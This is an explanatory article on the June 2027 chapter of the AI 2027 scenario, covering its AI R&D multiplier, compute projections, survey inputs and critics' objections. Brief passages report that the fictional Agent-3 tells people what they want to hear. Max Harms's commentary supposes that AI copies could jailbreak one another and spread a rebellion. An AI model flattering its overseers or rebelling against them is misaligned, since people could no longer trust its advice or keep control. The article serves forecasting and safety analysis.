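# AI 2027's "Self-improving AI" (June 2027): hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, the basis of the forecast and its critics

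## What the scenario says happens in June 2027

In June 2027 of the scenario AI 2027, the leading American AI company has 250,000 copies of its newest model doing AI research, and its methods improve about ten times faster than its human staff could manage without AI. AI 2027 calls this fictional company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. Five people wrote the scenario and published it in April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce it; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. It describes the near future of AI month by month and has two endings, a race that kills almost everyone and a slowdown that leaves humans in control. The June section, titled "Self-improving AI",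 comes before the endings diverge, so it belongs to both versions of the story.

The date was early even by the team's own forecasts. At publication, they thought 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) fell later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, as Alexander explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so roughly four futures in five would be slower. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and partly because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, as Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team also allowed that the events of 2027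 could run up to about five times slower or faster than written, and they have since revised their dates.

### Two measures of speed

AI systems get better in two ways. Companies use more computing power, or "compute", and researchers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The second is called algorithmic progress, and the tenfold figure for June refers only to that.

That figure is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the scenario's research supplements, defines by comparing two hypothetical versions of the same company. The first uses AI to improve its algorithms, while the second may not use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. Neither may add much compute. If the second needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is N.

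The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the hours researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so a 10x multiplier is a far stronger claim than that code gets written ten times faster. It measures relative speed, not how long that speed can last. AI 2027 gives an example in which human research halves the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. A 100x multiplier would then halve it every 3.65 days, but only for some weeks or months, because the AIs would soon reach the diminishing returns that human researchers would have met after five or ten years.

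The overall progress speedup takes in compute as well. The authors assume that algorithms have supplied about half of ordinary AI progress and growth in compute the other half. Faster research does not bring new chips any sooner, so in June the compute half still moves at its normal pace:

½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

AI 2027 gives this as "about 5x". For any multiplier M, the same calculation gives (M + 1)/2, which is close to half of M when M is large. So in June, OpenBrain's AIs improve only about five times faster, even though its algorithms improve ten times faster.

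### From Agent-2 to Agent-3

In early 2026, OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. Its successor, Agent-2, can triple the pace in January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which means designing experiments and getting them to run. But its research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and reading the results correctly, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. So every researcher in effect becomes the manager of a team of AIs, choosing the experiments for them to implement.

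In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in long strings of internal numbers, which carry far more information per step than written text. The other is a training loop in which the model uses a lot of compute to reach better answers than it normally would, and OpenBrain then trains it to reach the same answers with less. The result is Agent-3, which AI 2027 describes as a fast and cheap superhuman coder.

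Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superhuman coder" as an AI system with which the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The speed requirement applies to finishing tasks, so the AI need not think or type at 30 times human speed. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, sped up 30 times.

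All of that labour raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4. Faster coding doesn't reduce the machine time that experiments take, and someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. OpenBrain therefore has its new coders work on training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks, above all research taste and coordination in large groups. In a typical exercise, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and they score higher for more impressive results.

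| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Multiplier | Overall speedup, (M + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4x | 2.5x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10x | 5.5x |

Between March and June the number of copies grows by a quarter, while the multiplier more than doubles. Most of that rise has to come from better judgement in each copy and better organisation among them, so the June figure depends largely on an assumption about how fast an AI company can train research taste.

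### Inside OpenBrain in June

OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running the 250,000 copies, a number the authors took from projections of chip supply. The copies write, test and release code without supervision. Another 25% of the compute goes to experiments, huge numbers of small ones every day, and the copies report the results up a chain of command made up mostly of other copies. The authors describe a giant corporation of AIs inside the human one, with its own subdivisions and managers, and with some advantages no human firm has, such as the ability to copy or merge its workers. At 10x, this corporation makes close to a year of ordinary algorithmic progress each month. (The 10x itself rests on small surveys and a good deal of judgement.)

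The other two-thirds of the compute goes elsewhere. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the supplements, projects that a leading company will have the equivalent of about nine million Nvidia H100s in the second quarter of 2027. It will use 27% of them for training, 23% to produce synthetic training data, and 19% to serve paying customers. Experiments get 21% in that quarter and 28% in the next, and the story's 25% falls between the two. Dean estimates that OpenAI used only 4% of its compute for experiments in 2024.

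The company uses just 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers, despite how good they are. Chips that are running researchers can't run experiments, and Dean expected that by then research labour would be abundant and compute for experiments would be scarce.

The shortage of compute also changes how OpenBrain trains its models. It starts no new giant training runs in June and relies on near-continuous reinforcement learning, in which the existing model attempts tasks and the company adjusts it according to how well it did. AI 2027 gives one reason, that compute has become the bottleneck. Dean's projections, in which Agent-2's training lasts about a year, imply another. If OpenBrain began a run of that length in June and the multiplier held at 10x, the methods built into the new model would be out of date by ten years of ordinary research when it was finished. Updating an existing model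 lets each improvement take effect almost at once.

Agent-3 also begins to advise on company strategy, including how to allocate resources and how to handle the government. It builds a good record on short-term decisions. When its advice is hard to check, its habit of telling people what they want to hear makes it less useful. AI 2027 says Agent-3 is not yet superhuman at this kind of work.

### What the humans still do

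Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute. Some have not noticed, and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. Others watch the performance graphs climb. The best researchers no longer write code but still add something, because the models have had trouble matching their taste and their planning. Even they often propose an idea only to receive a report that the AIs tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. They work in shifts around the clock and still wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. (At 10x a week of progress takes about 17 hours, so this is a little generous, unless they went home early.)

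According to the chapter, research would slow by 50% without the humans. That would cut the multiplier from 10x to about 5x, and the overall speedup from 5.5x to 3x. By definition, the humans would work at 1x without modern AI, so the 10x they reach with the AIs is well above the 6x sum of what each group could do alone. Adding a few tired people, who spend most of their day trying to keep up with the reading, doubles the AIs' rate of progress.

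This makes sense if the humans' main contribution is choosing experiments. When experiment compute is scarce, choosing better experiments gets more out of the quarter of the company's chips that run them. AI 2027 predicts that research taste will be among the last skills that AIs acquire because feedback is slow and there is little data to learn from. Code can be tested in minutes, but it can take months to learn whether a line of research was worth following.

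The AIs of June fall short of the scenario's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. To qualify, an AI must meet the 30-times-faster, 30-times-as-many standard across the best human researcher's whole job, including deciding what to try. Dean classes the AIs of the second quarter of 2027 as superhuman coders and expects superhuman researchers in the third quarter, while the story has them arrive in August. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 5x for a superhuman coder and 25x for a superhuman AI researcher. June's 10x falls between these and corresponds to a coder with some of a scientist's judgement.

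### The "country of geniuses"

At the start of the June chapter, OpenBrain now has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a real competitor in the race that the scenario describes. He used it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) to sum up what he meant by "powerful AI". Fortune (2026) reported that he used it again in a January 2026 essay, which put such AI as little as one to two years away, a range that includes June 2027.

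OpenBrain does not yet have a "country of geniuses" by Amodei's definition. He specified millions of instances, and OpenBrain runs a quarter of a million. Its AIs do fall within the range he expected for speed, 10 to 100 times that of a human, since Agent-3 runs at 30 times in March and its successor at 50 times in September. In both accounts, the AIs carry out long tasks by themselves, as a capable employee would. The large difference is in breadth. Amodei's geniuses are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he named biology, mathematics, engineering and writing alongside programming. Agent-3 is superhuman at coding, but even in machine learning, its specialty, the best humans still have better research taste. Something like Amodei's country appears in the scenario about six months later, since Dean projected around a million copies of a superintelligent AI, one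 far better than any human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027.

Amodei was also more cautious about what such a country could get done. He argued that intelligence is one of several inputs, and that adding more of it helps less when the others run short, just as extra pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. The other inputs and limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, laws and social habits, and physics. OpenBrain faces a similar shortage in June, when it has plenty of Agent-3 copies but too little compute for their experiments. Much of the rest of his list doesn't apply to OpenBrain, because it runs its experiments in its own datacenters and doesn't have to wait for cell cultures to grow or clinical trials to be approved. A country of geniuses would therefore face fewer limits in AI research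 than in the medical research that fills much of his essay.

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that AI would probably build better AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because of the same diminishing returns. The footnote does not directly contradict a 10x multiplier, since he was writing mainly about the pace of science outside AI and expected AI itself to keep getting smarter quickly. But he gave self-improvement less weight than AI 2027, which bases its account of the second half of 2027 on it.

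## The calculations and surveys behind the forecast

The figure of 250,000 copies comes from a projection of how many chips OpenBrain will have and how much memory those chips will have. The 10x multiplier comes from the authors' own estimates and four informal surveys of AI researchers, three of which had eight respondents or fewer.

### How many copies the chips could run

Dean started with the world's supply of AI chips. He expected it to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with chips getting 1.35 times better and factories making 1.65 times as many each year. He also expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% to 20%. These projections give OpenBrain nine million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2027. AI researchers run on 6% of them, which Dean rounds up to 600,000.

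The model on those chips has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that a company adjusts when it trains a model. Dean took an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and multiplied it by the square root of 1,000, because he expected training runs to use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. The result is about 6 trillion, which he rounded up generously to 10 trillion. He projected 400,000 copies of this model, each producing 290 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, and AI 2027 puts human thinking at 10 words a second, so each copy thinks roughly 20 times as fast as a person.

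OpenBrain could instead have more copies that think more slowly, or fewer that think faster. To produce one token, a chip has to read the whole model from its memory, along with a record of what each copy has read and written so far. All the copies on a chip can share one reading of the model, so adding copies raises the total output. But each copy adds its own record that the chip has to read, so every copy waits longer for its next token.

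Dean worked this through for 1,000 chips of a kind he expected OpenBrain to design, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second. The model takes up 5 terabytes on each chip, and allowing for other uses leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' records. Each copy's records take about 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies fit on a chip and 440,000 on all 1,000. To produce one token for every copy, a chip has to read the model and all the records, 16 terabytes in total. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second, only about three times human speed.

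At the other extreme, he spread each instance of the model over ten chips and had it serve only ten copies. Ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second and now need to read only 5.3 terabytes per token, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second, or 100 times human speed. But a thousand chips make only 100 of these groups, which serve 1,000 copies in all, so total output falls from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

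The story's 250,000 copies in June are well short of Dean's 400,000, but the same chips could support either number. If n copies share a group of ten chips, his figures give each of them this speed:

tokens per second = 7,200 / (5 + 0.025n)

OpenBrain's budget in that quarter is 6,000 of the new chips, or 600 groups. With 400,000 copies, the formula gives each about 330 tokens a second, a little above Dean's 290. With 250,000 copies, it gives each about 470, or 35 times human speed. For March, when the budget is 4,000 chips, it gives each of 200,000 copies about 410 tokens a second, which matches the story's 30 times human speed. So the story seems to have fewer, faster copies than the supplement. Dean wrote that he could only "naively speculate" about whether a company would prefer more copies or faster ones, and assumed it would value both about equally.

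A copy is also less than a whole worker. According to a footnote in AI 2027, each superhuman coder has roughly eight copies of Agent-3 working behind it. (The story's own totals for March, 200,000 copies and 50,000 coders, imply four.)

Dean thought that in 2024 OpenAI needed only about 1% of its compute for AI help with research, enough for about 16 minutes of generated text per employee per day. He raised the share to 6% for 2027 and held it there all year to protect the compute budget for experiments. If OpenBrain doubled the share in June by taking chips from experiments, it would have twice as many copies but nearly 30% less compute for experiments.

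### From 100x coding to 5x research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman coder by asking what a research team would do if code cost almost nothing. They put the total coding speedup at about 100x, because the agents are faster and more numerous than human coders. Experiments still take as long to run, so most of the gain has to come from using cheap labour to get more out of the same chips.

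They expected the largest gain from what they called flexible prioritisation. If a company today gave its best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them, the team would go only perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the team could go nearly five times faster, and it would be worth putting all the company's chips behind one project for a while.

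The coders can also redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale, and write more elaborate ones that test several things at once. They can look for bugs before a run starts, monitor it overnight and stop it once the answer is clear. But they are all copies of one model and may share its blind spots.

| Factor | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 | 3 | 2.12 |
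| Smaller experiments | 1.2 | 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 | 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |

None of the five ranges comes from data. Their midpoints are geometric (the square root of low times high) and multiply to 5.8. The authors' simulation gave the same figure, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They considered reasons to go higher, such as a superhuman coder also helping to choose experiments, and reasons to go lower. They settled on 5x, which they said was "just a guess".

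### Three estimates for a superhuman researcher

For the next milestone, an AI that is superhuman at all of AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods. The first extended the list above with wider ranges and two new factors for better research taste. It gave 417x, which they rejected because they thought it was too high. They still took the result as a reason to lower the 5.8x a little, since the same method had produced both.

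Their second method starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster but have no more chips, so they have a thirtieth of their usual compute per hour of their own working time. To estimate how much this would slow them down, the authors used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median researcher expected to work between 1.2 and 2 times faster with ten times the compute. Six AI safety researchers on Slack also estimated their pace with a tenth of the compute, and their median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute, so the authors lowered this to 40%.

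If every tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

The authors mistakenly give 0.22 for this expression. They multiplied 30 by 0.22 to get about 7x, but the correct figure would have given 7.7x. Their adjustment to the poll matters much more, since the 60% that the Slack researchers reported would have given 14x, twice the authors' result.

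They then changed the imaginary company step by step until it matched the real milestone. Thirty times as many workers would triple the pace, by their own estimate. For the effect of making every worker as good as the best, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best employee, compared with everyone being as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already has some of its best people, so the authors took the square root, 2.5x. Finally, they roughly halved the result because the AIs would all be alike:

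7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The third method uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. Their guesses for the overall speedup in AI progress centred on about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate the speedup in algorithmic progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5x for quality, which gave 24x.

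AI 2027 adopted 25x, partly because the second and third methods had "surprisingly converged". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the 2.5x from the same eight friends. The third also leaves out the penalty for sameness, which would have lowered its result to about 12x. The ranges are also very wide, at 8 to 139 for the second method and 5 to 112 for the third.

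The interviews are also a reason to doubt the 5x for superhuman coders. The interviewees estimated the overall gain and, separately, the gains from better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. Multiplied together, the separate estimates came to about 14x, nearly three times the interviewees' overall figure. If multiplying factors inflates the total this much, the 5.8x is probably too high as well. The interviewees also disagreed about the factors. One thought companies already used their chips so efficiently that there was little left to gain, while another expected large gains from organising the work better. Forethought found all five through existing professional contacts, and warned that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

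### Why 10x falls in June

The forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a date that depends on another supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Its first method extends a trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In March 2025 the best model could do tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected this length to double every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of about six weeks, while Lifland thought it would need to manage ten-year tasks. Even six weeks is ten doublings away, which would take until late 2028 at a steady pace, so reaching it in 2027 requires the doublings to speed up. A second method added time for the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work, though the authors later found a coding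 error that had made its median about nine months too early. Both methods made 2027 one of the most likely years. Overall, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, while forecasters at the firm FutureSearch gave 2033.

To forecast progress after March, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate how many years OpenBrain's human staff would need, without AI help or extra compute, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They guessed two years if it only lacked the right training exercises, and about five if those exercises needed much more compute or if the gap turned out to be a scientific problem. Their overall estimate for the cases where work remained had a median of four years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

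The multiplier rises from 5x to 25x as the work gets done. Its midpoint on an exponential path is √(5 × 25), or about 11, and four years divided by 11 is a little over four months. The published median is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years (just under four months), because it includes the 15% chance of no wait.

The same path shows when the multiplier should pass 10x. That point is 43% of the way from 5x to 25x, or about 1.7 of the four human years. At an average multiplier of about 7x, reaching it takes three months, from March to June. The close match between the story and the forecast is not independent support for the date. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones and otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. They finished it late and changed little in the story to fit it.

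The forecast's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is July 2027, a month earlier than in the story, and its 80% range runs from March 2027 to March 2028. Four FutureSearch forecasters gave a later combined median of 0.55 years, or October 2027, with a range that extended to April 2029. If the multiplier followed the same path at their pace, it would reach 10x in July, so their median would barely change the June chapter. The slow end of either range would change it a great deal, because the multiplier would still be close to 5x in June.

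### Measurements, surveys and guesses

| Input | Figure used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AIs could do in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurements |
| World stock of AI chips at the end of 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents | Dean's extrapolation from reported production |
| Share of compute for AI researchers | 6% | Dean's guess |
| Pace of research with a tenth of the compute | 40% | Poll of six people, lowered by the authors |
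| Gain if everyone matched the best researcher | 2.5x | Survey of eight people, scaled down by the authors |
| Overall progress with 30 fast copies of everyone | 5x | Interviews with five people |
| Multiplier for a superhuman coder | 5x | The authors' guess |
| Human work from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | The authors' guess |

The number of copies is better supported than the multiplier. Dean labelled his sections on chip production and on running AI researchers "uncertain but informed". He called the section containing the 6% share a best guess, and noted that it depends on AI advancing as quickly as the scenario says. An error in that share would change the number of copies roughly in proportion, but would probably change the multiplier much less, since the authors expected steeply diminishing returns from extra labour.

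The multiplier and the calendar rest mostly on judgement. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. The human-only years matter most for the calendar, since doubling them doubles the wait. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of the human-only years were the method's biggest weakness. Researchers can at least imagine having a tenth of their compute, but he didn't know how to ask anyone how long it would take to get from one kind of AI to another when neither exists yet.

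## Arguments that the forecast is too fast, and the replies

A critic can accept the forecast date for the superhuman coder but doubt the 10x speedup, or expect that speedup to come years after June 2027. The objections about compute and diminishing returns mainly concern the speedup, while the most detailed criticism of the forecast's mathematics concerns only the date.

### Experiments need compute

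Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that adding researchers doesn't add chips to run those experiments. Among the areas of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admitted it can't show how far clever researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

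Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But companies' compute for experiments also grew quickly over those years, so we can't tell from this record what researchers would have achieved with a fixed supply.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If K is compute, L is research labour and R is the pace of progress, and all three equal 1 at today's company, a standard formula is:

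R = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose the company keeps its compute fixed and raises its labour a thousandfold. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is close to this, at 30 × 30 = 900 times.

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 4.5x | 5x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
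| 1 | 0 | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330x | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). A 10x pace requires an elasticity of at least 0.77, even with unlimited labour. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 from US manufacturing. At 0.7, no number of Agent-3 copies could get OpenBrain to 10x. The equal weights on compute and labour are also an assumption. If compute had a weight of 0.3, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 would be about 17x.

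Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies should have shifted heavily towards it if it can easily replace labour. Using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies used about six times as much compute per employee when its relative price halved.

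They then repeated the calculation with experiments in place of raw compute. A researcher may need to test an idea on something close to the size of the largest models, and those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips have become cheaper. Companies still devoted more of their spending to compute, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which a thousandfold increase in labour wouldn't speed up research at all.

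So the same 27 observations are compatible with a 330x speedup and with none. Both estimates also depend on a crude assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second calculation, this holds constant the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to compare. They warned that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper on self-improving AI, left the bottleneck on experiments to future research.

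Tom Davidson replied to Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that economists often estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so applying their estimates to a thousandfold increase means extrapolating far beyond the data. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers can run the same experiment at a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. His evidence that smarter researchers matter a lot includes Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends, so on that point he doesn't offer independent support for AI 2027.

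His best argument concerns the large experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were truly the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. (Companies also hired many more researchers in that time, which may have made up for some of the loss.)

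Davidson thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0. In the formula, that gives a pace of 10x to 32x for a thousandfold increase in labour. He still gave only a 10–40% chance of a full software intelligence explosion, which he defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. The June chapter requires much less. A company could reach 10x and stay there for some months even if compute later stopped it from going faster.

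In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu still rejected the intelligence explosion as implausible. They did expect AI to transform the world and eventually make the economy double every year or two, so their disagreement with AI 2027 is about the route and the date.

### Ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of compute, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whitfill and Wu's model expresses this in an equation for the growth of algorithm quality, A, where F is research effort and θ is a constant:

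dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement gets harder as algorithms get better. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The two combine into a measure of returns, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AIs do all the research and software efficiency doubles. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last one. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the doublings take equal time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and the acceleration fades out, although the AIs keep getting better.

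Erdil and Barnett reported that Epoch's earlier estimates across several kinds of software made acceleration about as likely as not, if researchers' effort were the only input. Davidson was more optimistic, and thought the returns were "comfortably good enough" if compute imposed no hard limit. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), AI 2027 assumed r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The team had worked backwards to these values from its guess at how many years humans alone would need to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, so the assumed acceleration had no other evidence behind it.

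Diminishing returns affect the 10x multiplier less than they affect everything that depends on absolute progress, such as how soon Agent-3 leads to a better model and how soon that model raises the multiplier again. The multiplier compares OpenBrain with a company whose human researchers face the same hard problems, so harder problems slow both.

### Is the model more than a set of guesses?

The most detailed criticism of the mathematics is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It covers only the forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives.

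Lifland and Jurkovic gave roughly 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity by then whatever the starting task length. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

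The curve's shape also had little support in the data. METR's series had 11 points, and titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. On one curve, the length of tasks AIs could manage reached infinity by 2030. On the other, it was a few months by then. The model also added a speedup from AI's help with research to either kind of curve. When titotal ran the model's speedup calculation backwards, the result implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3–30%.

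Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in the comments and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They accepted several corrections, including that a graph they had used to publicise the forecast did not represent the model's typical path. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve but kept the curve, because they thought the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than the step from one day to ten. They also defended using judgement where data was missing, and called their model the "least bad" available. An updated version still gave about a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

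The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal's demand for agreement with past data went too far in places. His objection is fair for a forecast of something unprecedented, but it doesn't justify a curve that gives nearly the same result whether it starts from 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes. Titotal's criticism of the forecast date holds up well.

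titotal's critique has much less to do with the 10x than with the superhuman coder's arrival date. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2030, AI 2027's estimates for the following three months would be the same except for the dates. titotal was confident that a software-only singularity would not work, but didn't argue for this in the critique.

The small surveys are a weakness in the forecast of speed. With eight independent answers, a 93% confidence interval for the median runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The respondents were also the authors' friends, and surveying more people from the same circle wouldn't fix that. Even a larger survey might not settle much, because people who know the field disagree widely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes this disagreement over how much a large workforce of AI researchers would accelerate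 progress. Some experts expect several years of progress in a single year, and others think harder problems or scarce compute would block the feedback loop.

### Organisations and the outside world

Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would automate research before most other work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do required abstract reasoning alone. The rest also required skills such as laboratory work, coordinating with other people, or keeping a long project on course. They concluded that an AI able to do all of these tasks could already do most ordinary jobs, so people would notice waves of automation well before research sped up dramatically.

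This argument applies better to medicine than to OpenBrain, whose researchers don't prepare tissue samples. AI research does require coordination and long projects, and in AI 2027 too, AI acquires these abilities late, with OpenBrain training Agent-3 on them after March. Erdil and Barnett also noted that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly argues that AI will write better code but "the stacks we are working on" will keep largely the same constraints.

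In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms argued that the scenario was too smooth because its authors had asked at each step what would most plausibly happen next. Projects planned this way tend to run late, since the plans leave out accidents, and more accidents slow a project down than speed it up. Harms works at MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, and he shares the authors' fear that it will kill everyone. His most likely date for humans losing control is 2028, only slightly later than theirs.

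For March 2027, he expected the bottlenecks to "pinch harder" and thought 4x was a slight overestimate. He expected models at Agent-3's level to be starting heavy post-training, the stage after a model's main training run, in June and gradually coming into use inside the companies, whereas in the story they have been working since March. He placed the "country of geniuses" nearer August, and thought there would be several because he expected the leading companies to stay close together. Kokotajlo also wrote in December 2025 that he no longer expected any company to have OpenBrain's lead. A closer race could matter for June because the scenario's many copies and experiments depend on one company holding a large share of the world's chips.

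In comments on September, Harms describes two problems that could arise inside the corporation of AIs. One is managerial bloat, in which combining the work of so many AIs takes exponentially more compute. The other is that groups of AIs might pick up ideas that lead them to jailbreak one another, so that a rebellion spreads through the workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x for a superhuman coder includes a small penalty because the copies are alike, but none for the work of managing them. OpenBrain could handle some bloat, because its AI researchers use so little of its compute, but a lot of bloat would leave fewer chips for experiments.

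Most of his other obstacles, such as tariffs on chips or a blockade of Taiwan, are outside the company. They would have little immediate effect on a company whose datacenters were already running, but they would matter more if they came early, because they would slow the growth in chip supply that Dean's forecast depends on.

### The authors' December 2025 model

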